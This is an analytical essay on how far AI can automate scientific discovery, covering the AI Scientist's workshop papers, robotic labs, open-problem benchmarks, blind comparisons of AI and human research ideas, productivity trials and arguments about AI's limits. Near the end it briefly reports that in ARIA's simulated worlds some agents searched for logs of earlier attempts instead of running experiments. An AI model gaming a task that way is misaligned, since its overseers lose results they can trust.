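To get an outside opinion, the researchers sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a method for helping neural networks generalise hadn't worked, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The researchers then withdrew it as planned.

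This result is weaker than it sounds. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with under a third at the main conference, and Sakana judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also chose which papers to submit. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sensible and clear, usually without rerunning the experiments, so acceptance is weak evidence that the finding is true.

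The system made basic errors. Sakana found that one of the system's papers had credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher. When Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version, five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It also presented long-established ideas as new, which is a serious fault in a system meant to make discoveries.

However, these versions ran on language models that are now well out of date. The *Nature* paper includes evidence that the system's papers improved as the underlying models did. The automated reviewer did the scoring, but its verdicts matched real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers' did. I expect coding errors to be much rarer with current models, but I am less sure that the ideas would be more original.

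### What a test takes

The laboratories closest to full automation today improve something by trial and error. Singh, Lane and colleagues describe such a system in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*. It needs only an enzyme's sequence and a way to score its performance. Software picks the variants, and robots build and measure them. According to a summary from CABBI (2025), an American bioenergy research centre, four rounds over four weeks made one enzyme 16 times as active and another 26 times, with no more than 500 variants for each.

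That works because each round produces a number. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project that also relied on numerical results, in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks let a GPT model design experiments for an automated laboratory. The model searched for cheaper mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell by about 40%. Nobody could search for ART's unknown function this way, because no score measures progress towards finding out what it does.

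Where designing molecules and testing them are separate steps, AI has mostly shortened the design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes asking Claude to design small proteins that stick to 15 chosen targets. A design campaign used to take experts months for each target, and more recently days or weeks. Outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins, and eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded with 14 of the 15. Adaptyv, which did some of the testing, rated the models at expert level. This result is better confirmed than most of the other cases because people outside the company did the measuring. But testing still takes weeks however fast the design is, even though Adaptyv has automated its lab work.

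Some measurement has also become faster, at least the reading of data. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that, for one chemical sample, the laboratory's finished analysis arrived four days after the first measurement, while Claude's took under 25 minutes.

Tests in patients take longest. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug against it, rentosertib. The company says it went from choosing the protein to the first trial in people in under 30 months. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres after 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety and its groups were small, so the result is encouraging, but larger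 and longer trials are needed to show whether the drug works.

| Case | Where the testing happened | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist | On a computer | Hours for a whole paper |
| ART search | On a computer, before any laboratory work | 21.5 hours |
| Berkeley materials | Robot furnaces | One material every seven hours on average |
| Enzyme engineering | Robots | One week per round |
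| Claude's protein designs | Partly automated outside laboratories | Weeks |
| Robin | Cultured cells, handled by people | Two and a half months for the project |
| Rentosertib | Patients | 12 weeks of treatment in one trial |

Costs are harder to compare because few of these teams publish them. The ART search used 215.6 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes. Even at a high price of $50 per million tokens, that comes to about $11,000. Anthropic has since had to pay for a laboratory and a team of biologists to find out what ART does, which they had not determined by October.

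## Tests, trials and publication records

The discoveries of 2026 show that AI systems can produce new results, but not how often. Companies announce the problems their systems solve and rarely list the ones they fail to solve, so a company that reports five solved problems may have tried ten or ten thousand. A success also doesn't show what would have happened without AI. For example, specialists might soon have published the DNA repeats that Claude found.

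Researchers can measure how much AI adds by testing it on problems chosen in advance and counting the failures, giving it to some scientists and not to others, or comparing whole fields before and after AI arrived. These methods produce test scores, working times and numbers of papers, which are only indirect measures of discovery.

### Exams made of unsolved problems

Most benchmarks use questions with known answers, so even a perfect score can't show that a system would find something new. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 82 open problems from the literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Seven AI systems had up to 12 hours per problem, with a computer but no internet access. Since there was no answer key, four AI models judged each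 attempt.

GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of the problems on average across the four judges, and no other system solved more than about 7%. In 84% of the reviews of Astra's work, the judge recorded a full solution or a substantial partial result. One problem was to determine whether the error in an estimate by the chemist Linus Pauling vanishes on networks where every point has more and more neighbours. Astra proved that it does for networks of any size, and all four judges accepted the proof. Another system proved this only for networks whose size was tied to the number of neighbours. Weaker attempts often checked a finite number of cases and then treated the result as general.

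Solving one in seven problems that specialists had left open is impressive. A specialist with 12 hours would probably solve very few of them, though nobody has tried this. But the one-in-seven figure is less reliable than a proof checked in Lean, because it depends on the judge. The most lenient judge accepted 15 of Astra's solutions, and the two strictest accepted nine each. Li and colleagues also favoured problems whose solutions are fairly easy to check, so the rate would probably be lower on open problems in general. More attempts might raise it, since each system submitted only one answer per problem, while OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes.

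*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) avoids AI judges by using 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. This makes the marking more reliable but favours problems whose answer is a formula, a number or a construction over those that need a long argument. Such tests can also go out of date quickly. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) introduces a set of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, and solutions to two of them appeared while the paper was in preparation.

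In all these exams, people had already chosen the questions.

### Whose ideas are better

AI's ability to choose good questions is harder to test, because nobody knows how good an idea is until somebody tries it. In most studies, experts rate ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas about language technology that experts had already rated on paper. They randomly assigned 24 ideas written by AI and 19 written by people to 43 researchers, who didn't know the source. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and a short paper, and 58 experts then reviewed the results blind.

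In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate 4,451 AI-generated research ideas, each tailored to the person rating it. A quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest, and 37% got the lowest score. In a smaller comparison, six group leaders in physics-related fields rated ideas from PhD students and from AI models without knowing which was which.

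*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models plan research. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight real projects. For each project, one person and three AI models each wrote a one-page plan, and four senior physicists rated all 32 plans.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them. They compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. Eleven reviewers also rated a blind sample of 96 proposals and 96 of the papers.

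| Test | AI models | Score for people's work | Score for AI's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues, ideas on paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6 out of 10 | 5.4 |
| Si and colleagues, after the experiments | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.0 out of 10 | 3.4 |
| Gu and Krenn, short ideas | GPT-5.2 | 2.5 out of 5 | 2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, one-page plans | Three from mid-2025 | 3.5 out of 5 | 3.5 |
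| Zhong and colleagues, proposals against papers | Six from 2025 and 2026 | 49 out of 100 | 39 |

In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones, scoring them 6.0 to 4.8. After people had tried the ideas, the scores were 4.1 for AI and 4.8 for humans. With only 43 projects, the final gap is too small to establish that the human ideas were better. But the fall in the AI scores is statistically clear, which suggests that experts overrate AI ideas before they are tested. The ties in Gu and Krenn's and Liu and colleagues' tests may therefore overstate the quality of AI ideas, since nobody carried those ideas out.

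The comparisons are also uneven in other ways. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that in Si and colleagues' earlier study the AI wrote 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the study used a selection of the AI's ideas but only one from each person. This is partly fair, because producing many ideas with little effort is a real advantage of AI if somebody can pick out the good ones. But that is hard, since the expert reviewers agreed only 56% of the time. In Gu and Krenn's comparison, the PhD students had ten minutes per idea and no internet, so AI's tie with them means little.

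Zhong and colleagues' test is probably biased the other way. People whose ideas failed in 2026 mostly didn't write papers about them, so reviewers compared human ideas that had survived testing with AI ideas that nobody had filtered. The test also didn't use the strongest models available. The best model it used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 47 overall, close to the papers' 49.

The test is more useful for showing where AI proposals fall short. Reviewers scored them nearly as high as the papers for presentation (58 against 63) but much lower for likelihood of success (50 against 71). The two models examined in detail matched human researchers' problems far more often than their methods. Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI's main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a workable approach. Their other measure, how often a model's ideas match those in the 2026 papers, seems a poor guide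 to taste, because Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but got the worst reviews.

Keeping reviewers blind is also hard. Reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' test suspected AI in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers. When two newer AI models rated the physics plans, they scored the AI-written ones almost a point higher than the human ones, while human reviewers saw no difference. A laboratory that used AI both to propose ideas and to choose among them might therefore favor ideas merely because they resemble the AI's own.

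### Sixteen correct answers in a row

A long research project also needs a system that rarely makes simple mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times.

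The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they passed an average of only 86% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92%, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 74%. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions or miscounted objects. More thinking helped much less on visual tasks than on mathematical and rule-following ones. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its pass rate by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on visual ones.

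The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than AI. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, a lower score than the best models got, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

Small error rates still matter in research. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 50 independent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. The proof checker Lean can catch the mistakes in mathematics, but in a laboratory somebody would have to notice that the AI had misread an image or counted the wrong cells.

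### Trials with and without AI

Exams test AI working alone, but most scientists use it as a tool. The best way to measure how much a tool helps is to randomly choose who gets it, and most large trials of this kind have involved programmers.

*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) summarises several studies of AI coding tools. Cui and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,867 professional developers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. Becker and colleagues studied experienced developers working on software they already knew well, and found that the AI tools of early 2025 made them about 19% slower. A 2026 follow-up suggests that newer tools may now speed up this kind of work, but the researchers couldn't reliably estimate the speedup, partly because it is hard to measure the time a person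 spends when AI agents do much of the work.

The results probably differ because AI help is less useful to people who already know the code. Many scientists, by contrast, write programs for their research without being trained programmers. Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested 69 students, researchers and professional developers both with and without AI. With AI, the typical participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the typical score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. A researcher who uses AI could therefore publish a result without fully understanding the program behind it.

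The largest randomised trial with scientists tested AI as a critic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,020 papers posted in the first half of 2024 on arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before publication. The researchers chose half of the papers at random and emailed their authors AI feedback. Those papers had 12.6% more revisions over the next month than the rest, but revisions are rare, so this is about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The gains were concentrated among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments.

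The trial shows that AI feedback changed what some authors did, but not that it made the papers better. The feedback came from 2024 models, and some authors may never have opened the email, so current models could have a much larger effect on people who want their help.

Scientists' own estimates are far more favourable. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists who used AI to write an assessment all said it made them at least twice as fast, and 31% said more than ten times as fast. No comparison group did the same work without AI, so these figures depend on the scientists' guesses of how long it would otherwise have taken.

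A widely cited 2024 study reported that AI had greatly increased discoveries at a company's materials laboratory. In 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, disowned the study and said it had no confidence in the data.

Important discoveries are rare, so a sound trial that measured them would need a very large number of scientists or many years, and by then the AI models being tested would be obsolete. Trials therefore measure things that happen often, such as finishing a programming task or revising a paper.

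### What the publication record shows

Publication records cover whole fields over long periods, but scientists decide for themselves whether to use AI. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics studied and 22% less engagement by scientists with each other's work.

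The productivity gap is too large to be the effect of AI alone. Ambitious scientists with money and good data are probably more likely to adopt AI, and would probably publish more even without it. That difference doesn't explain the narrowing of research topics as easily. One plausible reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so it draws people towards established subjects. If so, automated research could speed up work on known questions while new ones are neglected.

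Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to get closer to cause and effect by following the same authors over time. They used a program to detect AI-assisted writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million papers posted up to June 2024. After an author's first detected use of AI, output was higher than expected from the output of similar non-users, by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science).

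Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in the method. If the program flagged one paper in five at random, an author who posted five papers in March would be much more likely to get a first flag that month than one who posted a single paper. The month before a first flag, by definition, contains no flagged papers, so it tends to be a month of low output. When output returns to normal, AI appears to have raised it. By their formula, random flags on a fifth of papers would produce an apparent rise of 25% with no real effect. Assigning flags at random in the real data also produced a rise similar to the published one.

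Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the flaw is real, but show that it doesn't explain the whole association. Using methods that avoid the flaw, they still find higher output among AI users, from about 7% in a deliberately cautious comparison to 25% in a simple before-and-after one. The original 36% is therefore probably too high, but some link between AI use and output remains, though the researchers don't claim that AI caused the increase.

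AI-assisted writing is also getting harder to detect. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested detectors on 4,000 abstracts rewritten by 23 versions of AI models. A detector trained on one version caught almost all of that version's rewrites but could miss most of those by a later generation.

Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, counts papers instead of using detectors. Outside computer science, submissions to arXiv have run 17% above their previous trend since December 2025, shortly after companies released models that could work unsupervised for long periods. Mathematics rose most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, excluding those also listed under computer science. About two thirds of the increase came from a larger number of authors, not from a few people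 posting many papers each. Single-author mathematics papers rose by 70% within a year, as one would expect if AI were replacing some human collaborators.

Particle physics is a useful comparison because its theorists and experimenters share journals and conferences. Growth in theory papers rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. This fits the evidence from individual discoveries, where AI has advanced fastest in work that needs no laboratory. But mathematicians, whose output grew most, had the lowest use of AI coding agents in an early 2026 survey. They may have used other AI tools, or their habits may have changed after the survey.

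AI use has spread since then. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. That figure includes papers in which AI played only a small part.

The number of papers can double without the amount of useful knowledge doubling. From October, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Kusumegi and colleagues had already found that papers written without AI were more likely to be accepted by a journal or conference if their language was more complex, while the reverse was true of AI-assisted papers. Readers and reviewers have therefore lost one way of spotting weak work just as there is more of it to read. The growth models need a measure of useful ideas, and none of these studies provides one.

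### Rating AI research task by task

AI research is the field that matters most for a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that people do at a leading AI company, in six categories, and rates how far the AI of June 2026 automated each one. The tasks for running experiments, for example, include watching a training run for problems and getting it back on course. The rating scale resembles the levels of autonomy in the opening section but applies to single tasks.

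| Rating | What AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

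The list helps with interpreting benchmark scores because it shows which parts of the job a higher score covers. It is also more precise than O*NET, which has one broad entry for computer scientists. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which Epoch AI calls quite subjective, and they predate the models released since June. Some tasks may also disappear instead of being automated. For example, AIs doing research might not need to write memos for each other. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which the list would miss.

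Counting the highly rated tasks would also be a misleading measure of how close AI research is to full automation. If some tasks are weak links, one task rated 2 could hold back sixty rated 5. Epoch AI split up the tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to try a promising training method at full scale, because people disagree most about how soon AI will be able to do them.

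## Arguments about how far automated discovery can go

Test scores go out of date within months, so they can't show whether automated discovery has a limit. Some researchers argue that it does, because of how AI systems learn or how science works.

### Learning from examples

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped pioneer reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward instead of by example. In a recorded talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", he compares generative AI to the paper in an old joke, which a reviewer calls both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. A language model learns to continue text the way people did. Output that stays close to the examples is good because the examples were good. When the output departs from them, it does so partly at random, and this kind of training gives the model no way to tell whether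 the departure is an improvement.

According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton thinks discovery requires producing varied candidates, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. A baker who tries 50 flour mixtures, tastes the loaves and writes down the best recipe does all of this. A model trained only on recipe books can write 50 new recipes but can't taste the bread. The candidates needn't be blind guesses. In the transcript on FindTube's *Richard Sutton*, he says that good scientists don't pick theories at random, but that finding an answer is a discovery only if there was some uncertainty about it beforehand.

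Sutton's argument is against learning from examples alone, and he says several AI systems have already made true discoveries. His examples include AlphaGo, whose "move 37" overturned expert ideas about Go, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check. Both systems had a clear goal to measure their attempts against. He also lists AlphaFold, but it is a poor example because it learned mainly from protein structures that people had already worked out.

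The leading models of 2026 differ from the systems Sutton criticises because developers also train them by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark, and the models run code and check their work as they go. His account would predict their success in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result goes a little further. Lean didn't guide the search, so the agents had to judge their argument by reading it. The ability to evaluate that models learn on problems with known answers therefore seems to carry over to at least some problems without known answers. The Decoder calls it an open question how far this approach extends beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks.

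Producing varied candidates may be harder than evaluating them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the last stage of training, in which developers reward the answers human raters prefer, pulls models towards consensus. When they asked 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the models converged on similar ones. They also cite a test of how well people and models link remote concepts, in which the best models scored below the average of the top half of people, though a model could do that and still beat the typical person.

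A laboratory can introduce some variety among its agents, as OpenAI did by giving groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, but this doesn't help if every copy has the same blind spot.

### Combining old ideas

Economists often describe new ideas as combinations of old ones. In 1998, Martin Weitzman compared this process to cross-pollinating plants to get new ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* recounts that Thomas Edison got the idea of lighting homes with electricity from his light bulb and the existing networks of gas pipes. When the Hubble telescope's first images were blurred, astronomers sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening.

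If discoveries come from combining existing ideas, AI has a large advantage because it can consider far more combinations than a person can. A thousand ideas make about 500,000 pairs, which would take a person about four years of working hours to consider at one pair a minute. Ten thousand ideas make about 50 million pairs, which would take about four centuries. Almost all the pairs would be useless, so the main skill is recognising the few that are useful.

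Cheap testing also changes which combinations are worth trying. Lee Fleming found that inventions using unfamiliar components or combinations are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, so they include more failures and more breakthroughs. A scientist who can make only one attempt therefore has good reason to stay with the familiar, but a laboratory that can make a thousand and test them reliably should prefer the unfamiliar, because it keeps only the best result.

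Bisht and colleagues are more doubtful about discoveries that contradict existing knowledge. They accept that a language model could link two distant fields, as Claude Shannon did when he combined probability theory with electrical engineering to found information theory, but they don't think it would readily propose something described as impossible in its training text. In 1982, for example, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for crystals. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation.

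But most human scientists discarded Shechtman's observation too. Other chemists were hostile to him for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after he made it. The episode shows that a field needs a few people who trust an odd result over the textbook. Developers could instruct some agents to do the same, though nobody has shown that such agents would pick the cases where the textbook is wrong.

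In 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit-distance conjecture by recombining techniques from two fields of mathematics (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*). *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Nature*, says that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. He added that it still drew on ideas already in the literature.

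Companies may not use this ability to pursue distant ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models a company that chooses how distant the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger profits, which last until a competitor does better. AI helps most with distant combinations, so at first companies choose more distant ones. But AI also helps competitors, and a big discovery gives them more to build on. Past a certain level of automation, the threat of being replaced quickly can make companies prefer small, safe steps. Knowledge may still grow faster, because the small steps come more often.

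Joshua Gans finds the opposite order in models where AI fills gaps between known results. Moderately capable AI makes it easier to work on familiar questions, so scientists stay with them, and only very capable AI leads them to explore further. The evidence is also mixed. Hao and colleagues found in publication records that research narrows as scientists adopt AI. But Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that after AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structures were already known.

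Both models also leave out researchers with other motives. OpenAI pursued Navier–Stokes without any prospect of a monopoly on the answer.

### New principles and the Einstein test

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities (such as a better weather forecast), new laws (such as Kepler's), and new frameworks (such as calculus or general relativity). They list AI examples of solutions and laws but put a question mark for frameworks. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, had already judged that AI had done little to find new principles or laws.

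AI in physics has moved away from explanation. Early programs such as BACON produced equations a person could read. Many of the best-known recent systems, such as the weather model GraphCast, predict very accurately without stating any law. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to developers' incentives, not a fixed limit of the technology. They also accept that some subjects may have no simple theory to find. If protein folding is one of them, AlphaFold's predictions may be the best anyone can get.

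Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models themselves limit how far automated discovery can go. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a rule from many cases, for example that loaves with a certain enzyme stay soft. Deduction applies the rule to predict that a new loaf with the enzyme will stay soft. Abduction invents an explanation, as when a baker finds one soft loaf among stale ones and guesses that something in it stops starch from hardening. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

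His main example is general relativity. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, and he couldn't deduce his starting assumptions, because they were the premises. Shalyt and colleagues likewise write that Einstein began with principles about symmetry, found a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for evidence.

Abduction can, however, be a kind of search. Shalyt and colleagues suggest a system that proposes temporary axioms, derives their consequences with algebra software and revises the axioms when it meets a contradiction. This is Sutton's cycle, with consistency and simplicity as the test. They think the hard part would be choosing among the candidates, because new ideas are easy to generate and few physicists have written down how they recognise a promising one. This difficulty is serious, but it is far from showing that AI is structurally incapable of abduction.

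In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would accept success as proof of AGI. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing more generally whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs.

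By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and had worked out that gravity should bend light. He still had to realise that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and to find the equations. A system that passed the test with a 1911 cutoff would be using Einstein's own results to finish a project he had started. That would be very impressive, but a 1904 cutoff would better test whether AI can start such a project.

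张 describes Machina Mirabilis, a small model that an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. The researcher gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment of a person in a falling lift. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed, imitating the style of old physics without connecting the facts.

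These failures are weak evidence about AI's limits, because so little old text exists to train on. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913 for *A Language Model from 1913*, less than half of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of the collection. Much of the physics and geometry that Einstein relied on was in German or French. The table shows how their model, TypewriterLM, and some others scored on school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

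| Model | Latest text used in training | Size (parameters) | School science questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

The questions use modern language and knowledge, which puts the old models at a disadvantage. Even so, their scores are too low to suggest that they could invent general relativity.

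Later knowledge also leaks into models trained on old text. Libraries add stamps and notes to old books, and scanned text can contain phrases such as "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 correctly named the American president of 1936. Training such a model to answer questions usually involves a modern model, which brings in modern ideas. Luo and colleagues limited this by building every training answer from words in a pre-1913 passage, apart from common words such as "the". So a model could fail because it had too little text, or succeed because later knowledge leaked in.

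Hiding names from a modern model doesn't solve the problem either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model two rival explanations of the same evidence and asked which one reinterpreted it. One pair came from a real dispute over how to explain an 1887 experiment that had failed to detect the ether, the substance physicists thought carried light waves. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it, while Einstein offered a new theory.

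The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names and 48% without them, which is about chance. Even without names, it got relativity right every time, because it recognised the formula. This suggests the model was remembering history instead of judging explanations. However, the test used only one fairly small model and 60 trials, and a physicist might also struggle with the anonymous versions.

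Invented worlds avoid these problems because nobody has written about their laws. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, it learned a different, wrong law for each system. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, has since built simulated worlds with hidden rules for AI agents to work out. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments.

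Mathematics provides the best evidence so far that AI can produce new concepts. Besides the unit-distance result, Shalyt and colleagues mention a counterexample that Anthropic's Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain algebraic functions can be undone. The construction was hard to understand at first, but researchers later explained it geometrically and generalised it. These ideas are much smaller than general relativity, but very few human scientists have produced a new framework either, and most of the research counted in growth models consists of solutions and laws.

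### Who chooses the problem

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI has succeeded where people had already stated the problem well, defined success and supplied the data. Their running example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A program can propose materials that conduct lithium well, but somebody still has to decide whether the main obstacle is conductivity, how the material behaves where it touches the electrodes, or how hard it is to manufacture.

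They think AI makes this worse by drawing people towards whatever is easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what it can and treats everything else as unimportant. Models also learn from published papers, which leave out most failures and much of what experienced laboratory workers know, such as which published recipes need an extra step to work.

Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. But the 2026 proofs still fit their description, since people had posed all the famous questions decades earlier. Hassabis makes a similar point in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, where he observes that AI can play Go at a world champion level and asks whether it could have invented the game.

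Other evidence from 2026 goes against them. Claude's agents found the ART repeats in viral DNA during a side investigation that no one had asked for. Zhong and colleagues' test also suggests that recognising a problem worth solving isn't AI's weakest point, at least in computer science. But choosing the same problems as other researchers is easier than seeing that a field has been working on the wrong problem.

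People could also go on choosing the problems, since this takes much less time than solving them. If choosing and stating problems takes a scientist 5% of the working year, and machines do the rest almost instantly, the scientist could get through up to 20 times as many problems. A similar limit applies to an economy in which people keep one task in twenty. Human choice of problems would therefore hold back the research explosion in some growth models much more than it would hold back a tenfold speed-up.

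### Slow and ambiguous tests

Even an AI with excellent judgement has to test its ideas. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biology and medicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI that learns from such tests therefore gets feedback that is sparse, late and sometimes wrong.

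Ambiguous test results can hold back discovery more than slow ones. Suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 works, and a laboratory test correctly flags 90% of the good ones but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it flags about 51, and on average fewer than one of those works. Proposing candidates faster produces more false positives without raising the share of flagged candidates that work. A second, equally accurate test leaves about three candidates, each with roughly a one-in-four chance of working. A third raises that chance to about 85%.

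This works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. If all three use cells in a dish, and the drug fails because the human liver breaks it down, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

Automated laboratories help with cost and volume. They can also record every failure, which would fill one of the gaps Bisht and colleagues describe. In a 2016 study they cite, a model trained on failed, unpublished attempts to make a family of vanadium compounds predicted the right conditions better than experienced chemists. Robots can't do much about steps that have to happen in order. A laboratory whose cells need a week to grow can complete at most 52 rounds a year, however many samples it handles in each round. It also has to interpret the results, which is where the Berkeley materials laboratory went wrong.

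Simulation could remove the wait altogether, which is why Bisht and colleagues recommend training AI scientists against simulations. It works best where scientists already know the laws and only the calculation is hard, but it can fall short even there. Bisht and colleagues note that making a new material can take months, while the standard quantum calculation takes hours but gives only an indirect sign of whether the material is stable.

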